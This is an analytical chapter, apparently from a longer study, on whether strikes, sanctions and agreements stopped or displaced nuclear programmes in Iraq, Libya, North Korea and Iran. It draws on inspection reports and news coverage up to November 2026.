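On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy a research reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad, which the French called Osirak. The reactor had never run, but Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. According to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel had failed to persuade France and the United States to halt the project, and had bombed the reactor's core in 1979 while it awaited shipment in a French port.

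Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made varied widely. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collects several. The last column below applies the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqis | 2 kg | 4 years |
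| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israelis | 8 kg | 1 year |

Iraq could have reached these totals only if nobody noticed. Making enough for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who worked there every day. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could withhold. Critics pointed out that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His case is weaker for later years, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989, so the best protection against cheating could have lapsed shortly before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

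The reactor's purpose is harder to establish. Saddam Hussein said publicly in 1975 that buying it was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but this comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people with knowledge of the programme accuse of exaggeration or worse. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that no covert weapons programme existed before the strike. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, argues that Iraq wanted the reactor mainly for training, so that its scientists would learn skills they could use later if Iraq obtained a bigger reactor that inspectors didn't visit.

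### What Iraq built after the strike

Saddam had kept the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in prison since 1979. Three months after the strike he brought Jafar back to work on a secret weapons programme, which Jafar eventually ran.

| | Before the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 scientists | 7,000 scientists |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Organisation | No separate weapons body | Separate organisation with orders from Saddam |
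| Technical route | French reactor | Several methods of enrichment |
| Foreign access | French technicians and IAEA inspectors | IAEA inspectors, at declared sites only |

The figures for staff and money are Reiter's. They seem to conflict with Braut-Hegghammer's statement, in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), that Iraq had no staff or funding dedicated to nuclear weapons before June 1981. The 400 scientists were probably doing nuclear research of all kinds. Other accounts give lower figures for the growth. The Modern War Institute describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people. Even the lowest of these figures is a large expansion for a country at war with Iran.

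Woodward's figure is for "PC3" (Petrochemical Project 3), the programme's cover name from the late 1980s. The name was useful because a petrochemical project would normally buy pumps, valves and corrosion-resistant pipes. Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice. Reiter quotes him telling Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work continued elsewhere.

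*Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005) reports that Jafar's memoir dates Iraq's quest for weapons to the Israeli bombing. Iraqi scientists have an obvious motive for blaming the bomb programme on Israel, but some of the evidence is much older than their memoirs. The Independent (2021) reports that a US intelligence assessment of 17 August 1981, ten weeks after the strike, judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually acquiring a weapon. Jafar returned to work the following month, which fits that assessment.

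In the terms of the earlier worked example, the strike raised V, the value of a weapon to Saddam, and lowered d, the chance of detection. Reiter adds that Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants and hide the plants' heat from reconnaissance.

### Did the strike still buy time?

Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the best defender of the strike, argues that it closed the plutonium route and forced Iraq into enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower, but says that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

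Tamsett's case depends on Osirak having been a good source of plutonium. He says it could have produced 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli estimate. He also argues that without the strike Iraq could have spent its money on secret plutonium reactors. Iraq did start designing one in 1985, as Project 182, but the work never went beyond theoretical studies and laboratory work. The plan relied on parts salvaged from Osirak.

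By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. It was also building electromagnetic separators, which use large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions and collect the lighter ones separately. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright thought Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Iraqi engineers still had to solve problems with the explosives and other components, and those problems would have delayed a plutonium bomb just as much. So even without the strike, Iraq probably would not have had a weapon by 1991. The Gulf War, which Saddam provoked by invading Kuwait, stopped the programme.

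The strike also left behind about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered as reactor fuel in 1980. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to make a single bomb from its reactor fuel, but the war interrupted that work too.

If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no organised weapons effort before 1981, the strike prompted one rather than displacing it. If Hamza is right, the strike moved an existing effort to another technical route and made it much larger. Neither account makes the strike a success. But nobody can say whether Saddam would have started a secret programme anyway during the long war with Iran. Fields describes only fitful progress until 1987, so the later growth may have resulted as much from that war and better management as from the Israeli strike.

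Iraq also fits poorly with Braut-Hegghammer's own general hypothesis that an attack is most likely to discourage a state with little nuclear infrastructure, because rebuilding costs too much, and most likely to provoke one that already has advanced technology. Iraq had very little infrastructure in 1981, yet it responded to the attack by spending far more, perhaps because it had oil money. Syria fits the hypothesis better, since there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, though a civil war soon diverted its government's attention.

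### What inspectors found in 1991

After the Gulf War the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept sanctions in place until it did. Inspectors gained powers that no state had previously accepted in peacetime. In June 1991 one team photographed trucks carrying parts of electromagnetic separators away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found papers in Baghdad on Petrochemical Project 3, including work on a bomb design. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days.

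IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, but they had no right to enter other buildings on the site where some of the secret work was happening. Their reports were accurate about the material Iraq had declared but almost worthless as evidence about the rest. The IAEA responded with a voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

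### A programme that had really ended

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group's 1,200 inspectors searched Iraq for 15 months (Salon, 2004). The group judged that Iraq had done no nuclear weapons design work since 1991. According to the *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* (2004), Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and there were no credible signs that it had resumed production.

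Iraq no longer had the material or the budget for its programme. It had at first tried to preserve its nuclear scientists' skills, but its ability to restart decayed over the following years. Saddam's intentions are less clear. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended, with missiles and chemical weapons first, but Salon notes that he seems to have made no concrete plans. The main evidence of his intentions was his cryptic remarks and how his aides interpreted them. The programme had therefore ended, although Saddam would probably have liked to start another.

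Sanctions deserve some of the credit. The Survey Group attributed Iraq's decision not to make more chemical weapons to its desire to see sanctions lifted. The Washington Times (2004) reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the group, stressed that Iraq's ability to make weapons had weakened under sanctions. But Iraq had also lost a war, and inspectors spent seven years finding and destroying equipment. Few governments could reproduce that combination. The sanctions also severely harmed ordinary Iraqis.

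Few people believed that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, because it had done much of this secretly, without witnesses or proper records, and had continued to lie about what it used to have. It admitted to a biological weapons programme only in 1995, shortly before the defection of Saddam's son-in-law forced it to disclose much more. Inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until late 2002. PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004) gives Duelfer's explanation that American analysts had few sources inside the country and too little "ground truth". Saddam may also have wanted to leave some doubt about whether he still had weapons, because his senior officials regarded Iran as their main enemy in the region.

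Given that history, an inspection that found nothing could offer little reassurance. Suppose an analyst in 2002 thought there was a 90% chance of a hidden programme, and that inspectors had a 70% chance of finding it if it existed. If they found nothing, the analyst should still have put the chance at 73%. Inspectors would have needed an 89% chance of finding it for an empty search to lower the estimate to 50%. If the analyst made a mistake, it was in starting at 90%. Iraq's concealment before 1991 was good evidence that Saddam would cheat if he could, but much weaker evidence that he still had the means.

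Dual-use equipment added to the confusion. American officials said the strong aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were for centrifuges. The IAEA thought they were for artillery rockets, and the Survey Group later agreed. David Kay, Duelfer's predecessor, said the prewar assessments had been "almost all wrong".

Duelfer said in 2004 that he could not rule out a transfer of weapons material abroad before the war. His group later judged an official transfer to Syria unlikely, but it could not completely exclude displacement, even with more than a thousand staff and the support of an occupying army.

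*Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons* (Alexander, 2012) treats Iraq, Libya and South Africa as cases where sanctions helped. It warns that threats of regime change give leaders less reason to comply, especially when Congress adds other conditions to sanctions. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal American policy. By then Saddam had little reason to expect that full disclosure would bring sanctions relief.

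### Libya's chemical plants

Libya tried to move its chemical weapons work after outsiders exposed it. In the 1980s it built a plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, with help from a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, and called it a pharmaceutical factory. The Reagan administration publicly accused Libya of making chemical weapons there, and a German court later jailed the head of Imhausen. In March 1990 a fire appeared to wreck the plant, but American officials came to suspect that Libya had staged it.

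Libya then began tunnelling into a mountain near Tarhuna, south-east of the capital. American officials said in 1996 that this would be a huge underground chemical weapons plant, while Libya said it was part of an irrigation scheme. Libya was clearly trying to displace its weapons work to a site where rock would hide it from satellites and protect it from bombs. The site apparently never produced anything. Exposure probably helped prevent it from doing so, as did UN sanctions, which made specialised equipment harder to buy.

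### Khan's network and the 2003 bargain

Libya bought most of its nuclear programme from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's centrifuges. By the 1990s he was selling the technology privately through dealers and workshops in several countries. From 1997 his network supplied Libya with complete centrifuges, parts for many more, some uranium hexafluoride and documents describing a nuclear warhead. Libya also ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. An intermediary had made a similar offer to Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap.

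The exporting states that refused to sell to Libya had little control over Khan's private network, which bought components from ordinary factories and assembled the orders elsewhere. But the network was easier to penetrate than a domestic programme. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

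Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as they were preparing to invade Iraq. In December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longest-range missiles. In return, the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions during 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The UN had already lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the families of people killed in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie.

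The invasion of Iraq probably affected the timing of Libya's deal, and the seizure of the ship made it harder for Libya to keep anything back. Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, so neither event explains its original interest in a deal. Braut-Hegghammer points out that Libya, Iraq and Iran had all at some point offered the United States nuclear concessions in exchange for better relations.

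In January 2004 American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and components from Libya to Tennessee, and a ship followed with roughly 1,000 tonnes of centrifuge and missile equipment. Russia took back unused highly enriched fuel from Libya's research reactor. Libyan workers crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs. Removal worked unusually well in Libya because the country had never mastered the technology and would have needed another supplier like Khan to rebuild it. Iraqi engineers, by contrast, could have rebuilt a centrifuge from memory.

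Libya didn't give up everything at once. In November 2009 it delayed a shipment of used reactor fuel containing highly enriched uranium, complaining that Washington had been slow to deliver the benefits of the deal. The shipment left the following month. This is a small example of the leverage that Spaniel's model predicts.

Libya had also cheated. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent and a small extra quantity of the agent. Inspectors had worked in Libya for seven years without learning of them. The stock was small compared with the roughly 25 tonnes of mustard that Gaddafi had declared, and much easier to hide than a centrifuge plant. Nobody found a hidden nuclear programme. The bargain ended the nuclear work and most of the chemical work.

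### Did Gaddafi's fall make later bargains harder?

North Korean officials have often cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. In March 2011, a few days after Western air strikes on Libya began, the foreign ministry in Pyongyang described the 2003 bargain with Libya as a tactic to disarm the country before attacking it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, state media said that Saddam and Gaddafi had both fallen because they gave up their nuclear programmes. When an American official proposed Libya as a model in 2018, a North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Kye-gwan, called the comparison absurd because Libya had only just begun nuclear development, whereas North Korea already had weapons.

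Gaddafi's fall in 2011 doesn't explain why North Korea sought nuclear weapons, because North Korea had already tested them in 2006 and 2009 and had built a centrifuge plant by 2010. Its officials also had good reason to cite Libya as a justification, whether or not they believed it. Iran accepted strict limits on its programme in 2015, so Libya's experience didn't make agreements impossible.

Gaddafi's fall probably increased what North Korea would want in return for disarming. It also gave Kim Jong-un another reason to keep the weapons his father had already built. The assurances Libya received were informal, and North Korea could now doubt that its own would be any better. Bargaining theory calls this the commitment problem, and it is worst for a weak and unpopular government that expects to need protection long after its weapons are gone.

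### The freeze at Yongbyon

The North Korean crisis began in 1992, when the IAEA analysed samples from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, and found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. American analysts thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In spring 1994 operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the complex's small reactor, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site.

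Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and a fuel factory, and stopped building two larger reactors, while IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations.

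The freeze lasted about eight years. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so North Korea gave up making nearly 50 kilograms there. Another 25 to 30 kilograms remained in the used rods. Together, that is enough for about nine bombs at 8 kilograms each. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced well over 200 kilograms a year. The half-built structures had deteriorated badly by the time the agreement collapsed, so this part of the roll-back outlasted the deal.

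### The secret centrifuges and the collapse

Meanwhile, North Korea was buying centrifuge technology. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. North Korean buyers also sought large quantities of aluminium tube abroad. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied making the admission.

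The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then reprocessed the 8,000 rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

American intelligence agencies had better evidence of North Korea's purchases than of any enrichment plant. In 2007 officials told Congress that they had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still working towards large-scale enrichment. The North Koreans ended the doubt in November 2010, when they showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a modern hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was inside the fuel factory that the 1994 agreement had closed.

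His hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled inspectors who had returned under a later agreement. Nineteen months is very little time to develop, build and install 2,000 machines, so North Korea had almost certainly practised first at a site that inspectors had never visited.

### Displacement or delay?

The case for displacement is that North Korea kept the same purpose but switched to a technical route that the agreement did not monitor. It collected oil while it bought centrifuges, like the cheating government in the last column of the earlier worked example.

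A defender of the agreement can point out that the plutonium for North Korea's first bombs came from the reactor and rods that the freeze had controlled, because enrichment was still years from producing anything useful. In 2002 Washington responded to the unfinished secret enrichment programme by ending the agreement that restrained plutonium production. North Korea had broken its word, but the immediate result was that it gained several bombs' worth of plutonium.

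The disagreement is partly about when and why North Korea began its enrichment effort. In Miller's account, the secret programme followed American delays, which suggests that North Korea was hedging against a partner that wasn't keeping its promises. The reactors were years late, and Congress disliked paying for the oil. But if serious purchasing began soon after the signing, North Korea was probably planning to cheat whatever the United States did. Khan's dealings with North Korea were well under way by the late 1990s, but no public record dates the decision to pursue enrichment closely enough to choose between these explanations.

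On the available evidence, the agreement delayed North Korea's programme by about eight years while displacing a smaller part of it. The delay outweighed the displacement until the agreement collapsed. Even without a freeze, North Korea might well have started a centrifuge programme, as Pakistan did, and it would then have been pursuing both plutonium and enriched uranium in the 1990s.

### North Korea's enrichment sites in 2026

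The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and works mainly from satellite images and published photographs. By November 2026, the agency and other observers had described enrichment at several sites.

| Site | Reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yongbyon, original plant | New extension, complete on the outside by late October |
| Yongbyon, second plant | Two floors of centrifuges, with room for up to 28 cascades |
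| Kangson, near Pyongyang | Annex built in 2024, apparently operating since January |
| Kusong | Suspected enrichment site |

The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* describes the second Yongbyon plant and the Kangson annex. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported the new extension in November, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) also lists Kusong. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that four plants were running every day.

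Satellite images showed the second Yongbyon building before North Korea acknowledged it. The IAEA confirmed what it was by matching its layout to state media photographs of Kim Jong-un's June visit. Outsiders therefore know most about the plants that North Korea has chosen to show, as they did after Hecker's visit.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a London research group, that Yongbyon and Kangson together could now produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The plants' combined separative capacity would be about eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed for the Yongbyon hall in 2010. These are estimates of what the buildings could hold and produce, and nobody outside North Korea has measured their output.

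North Korea can also make plutonium again. Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that the small reactor closed in 1994 is probably still running. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest reprocessing campaign yielded 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. In April 2026, Grossi estimated that the country had a few dozen warheads, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*.

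Secret sites have also made a new deal harder to reach. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the main UN sanctions. Donald Trump refused, partly because American officials knew of enrichment elsewhere. Closing Yongbyon would still have removed all of North Korea's known plutonium production, but governments will offer less sanctions relief for one plant if they suspect that there are others. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), Kim has since said that he could return to talks if Washington drops its hostile policy and respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

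## Iran from the 2003 halt to the 2026 war

Unlike North Korea, Iran kept admitting inspectors, though on changing terms, while outsiders tried negotiation, sanctions, sabotage, a detailed agreement and finally two bombing campaigns. Its history can therefore be used to compare different policies towards one country, and how much outsiders could see under each.

### The weapons project and its successors

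Iran's organised bomb project, the AMAD Plan, began in the late 1990s under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and Revolutionary Guards officer. Its staff worked on explosives, the neutron source that starts a chain reaction, and fitting a warhead to a missile. Late in 2003 senior officials ordered them to stop. An opposition group had exposed the enrichment site at Natanz the year before, and American troops had just occupied Iraq. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted the project because of international pressure.

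According to the IAEA, the staff stayed on to write up their results, and Fakhrizadeh then led a series of successor bodies. The last, founded in 2011, was SPND, a research organisation under the defence ministry. In its December 2015 assessment, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards. It found that none of this work went beyond feasibility studies and acquiring relevant skills, and it had no credible sign of any such work after 2009.

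In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of the project's archive from a Tehran warehouse. Papers from 2003 show officials planning to continue research openly where it had a civilian explanation and to continue the rest in secret. This is unusually direct evidence that Iran intended to displace the programme. But Israel chose which papers to publish, and Iran calls them forgeries. Nearly all of them also predate 2004, so they can't show how much of the plan officials carried out. If the IAEA is right about the years after 2009, the secret part probably amounted to little.

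Of the four things to compare (people, money, material and purpose), the people clearly moved together under their old leader, so "renamed" fits the organisation. It is less certain that the purpose moved with them. American intelligence officials still said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the project. SPND looks most like the explosives work to which Park moved South Korea's warhead designers, because it kept its staff's skills available in case a later leader wanted a bomb.

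### Two years without enrichment

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment. It also began applying the Additional Protocol, and continued until February 2006.

Iran kept making centrifuge parts until a second agreement, in November 2004, suspended that work too. Inspectors confirmed that the suspension stopped the centrifuges for two years, but Iran used the time to finish a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. Hassan Rouhani, the chief negotiator, told Iranian officials that the calm created by the talks had helped them complete it.

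The European offer of August 2005 did not accept enrichment in Iran, and the United States was not a party to the talks. Iran restarted the Isfahan plant that month and its centrifuges early in 2006.

### The plant at Fordow

In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that the three governments knew. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to be useful for weapons.

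Iran argued that it had given enough notice. Under the original rule, a state normally had to provide design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. A later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the later rule in 2003 and abandoned it in 2007. The IAEA's regular report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) maintains that a state cannot change such arrangements on its own.

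Iranian officials say the threat of attack drove them to build underground. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the atomic energy organisation, repeated this on 29 November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The threat was real, but it doesn't fully explain the secrecy. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, working from Iran's stolen nuclear archive, traced Fordow to the AMAD years, when its planners meant it to produce weapons-grade uranium. If they are right, Iran moved the plant from a weapons project to a civilian agency and kept building. Once the plant was public, inspectors visited it regularly.

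### Sanctions and the 2015 agreement

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions demanding that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran instead expanded from a pilot cascade to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by late 2013, and from 2010 it enriched some uranium to nearly 20%. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer worm, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, and assassins killed several scientists, but neither stopped the programme's growth for long.

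In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, and American financial sanctions deterred many other buyers. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Secret talks with the United States in Oman followed, Iranians elected Rouhani president in 2013, and Washington dropped its demand for zero enrichment. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the eventual settlement. But the demand for zero enrichment had produced no agreement since 2006, and sanctions led to one only once Iran could escape them without giving up its centrifuges.

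The agreement of July 2015 had these main limits:

- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it in the form of gas, for 15 years.
- It would enrich with 5,060 old-model centrifuges at Natanz for 10 years, and would not enrich at Fordow for 15.
- Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its supply of uranium concentrate for 25.

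Monitoring centrifuge workshops and the uranium supply was the main protection against displacement. Inspecting only an enrichment plant would not reveal a second plant elsewhere. If inspectors also count every new centrifuge and track uranium from the mine, a cheating government has to duplicate the whole supply chain in secret, and a mistake at any stage could expose it.

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water.

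Critics correctly objected that Iran kept its machines and engineers, that it never had to admit to AMAD, and that the centrifuge limits would begin to lapse after about a decade. But on Spaniel's bargaining model, letting Iran keep its machines and engineers may have made a deal possible, because it preserved Iran's leverage.

### From American withdrawal to 60%

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran's oil exports soon fell further than they had before 2015, but this time Iran did not offer new limits. It stayed within the old ones for about a year, then broke them in steps. The new sanctions were at least as severe as the old but worked less well, most likely for the reason Miller gives, that Iran had complied with the agreement and was sanctioned anyway.

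Sabotage also continued. After an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, Iran said it would build the replacement inside nearby mountains. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh that November, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun, and parliament responded with a law ordering more enrichment and less inspection. In April 2021 another attack cut the power at Natanz. Iran began enriching to 60% within days and called this its response to the attack.

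In February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but from then on nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it was making.

Uranium enriched to 60% is nearly weapons-grade. By the separative-work formula given earlier, with 0.3% left in the waste, producing a given amount of uranium-235 at 60% takes about 97% of the effort needed at 90%. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The total contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for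 a first weapon, which gives the figure of ten weapons in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

A stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% also makes a secret plant much easier to build. Kemp's plant of 5,000 basic centrifuges needs a year to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material, which takes about 4,800 separative work units. Starting with 60% uranium and leaving the waste at 20% cuts that to 56 units, so about 60 of the same centrifuges could produce the same amount in a year. A real plant would need somewhat more, but it would still be tiny compared with Fordow.

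### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. On the same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing that day. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

According to the IAEA, the attacks affected seven facilities that had contained nuclear material, including all three known enrichment plants, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iranian officials said afterwards that the country was no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, which adds that the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived.

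In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Meanwhile, European governments had triggered a clause in the 2015 agreement, and the old UN resolutions were restored on 28 September. Iran calls the restoration void, and China told the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* meeting that the resolution endorsing the 2015 agreement had expired on 18 October. When the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticising Iran in November, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

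Even so, some inspections continued. According to the IAEA, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the strikes, all except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran did not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Khamenei, and inspections stopped.

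Accounts differ on whether this campaign hit nuclear sites. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) writes that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan all came under attack again. The IAEA gives a narrower list, drawn from commercial satellite images and letters from Iran:

- At Natanz, strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant and some non-nuclear buildings.
- At Khondab, they severely damaged a plant that makes heavy water, which the agency does not count as a nuclear facility.
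- At Bushehr, they damaged a structure about 350 metres from the power reactor.

The 2026 attacks hit nuclear sites, including Natanz. The IAEA's June report lists no 2026 strike on Fordow or Isfahan, but without inspections the list may be incomplete. Damage to an entrance also does not show what condition the underground halls are in.

A settlement seemed possible in June. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war. Presidents Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 17 June, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report. The two sides would settle what to do with the enriched uranium as part of a final agreement, and one method was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the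 memorandum over on 8 July. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that Washington had stopped meeting its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, describes the referral as a required step that the board had postponed for more than a year. The referral brought little new pressure. Russia and China, which both have a veto, tried to prevent a council meeting that six governments had called for 27 October, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026).

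Iran publicly refused access twice in November. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He also suspected that the inspectors really wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four Western governments then accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Eslami's statement, two weeks after Gharibabadi's, added a demand that the agency condemn the strikes.

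### The phases compared

| Phase | Main instruments | Known capability | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | European talks, threat of UN referral | Pilot cascade, switched off | Declared sites, with wider access under the Additional Protocol |
| 2006–2013 | Sanctions, sabotage | About 19,000 centrifuges, up to 20% | Declared plants, including Fordow from 2009 |
| 2016–2018 | Sanctions relief under the 2015 agreement | 5,060 centrifuges enriching, up to 3.67% | Plants, centrifuge workshops and uranium supply |
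| 2019 to June 2025 | Restored American sanctions, sabotage | 440.9 kg at up to 60% | Declared plants, but no workshops after February 2021 |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Air strikes, restored UN sanctions | Known plants out of use, stockpile not verified | Undamaged sites only |
| From 28 February 2026 | War, and a memorandum that lasted three weeks | No known enrichment, stockpile not verified | Bushehr only |

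Iran's known capability was low under the 2015 agreement and has been low again since the strikes. The agreement also let inspectors check that little was happening elsewhere, which they have not been able to do since the strikes. But Iran wanted to keep the agreement, so its example doesn't show what the same inspections would have found under a government determined to cheat.

Iran's nuclear capability sometimes grew despite inspection. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60% in plants that inspectors visited, and the inspectors could report the growth but could not stop it.

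### Missing uranium and missing evidence

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This means inspectors have lost track of the uranium but have not found that anyone took it. Tabnak, an Iranian outlet, makes the same point in introducing the report. It has reasons to stress this, but the point is correct.

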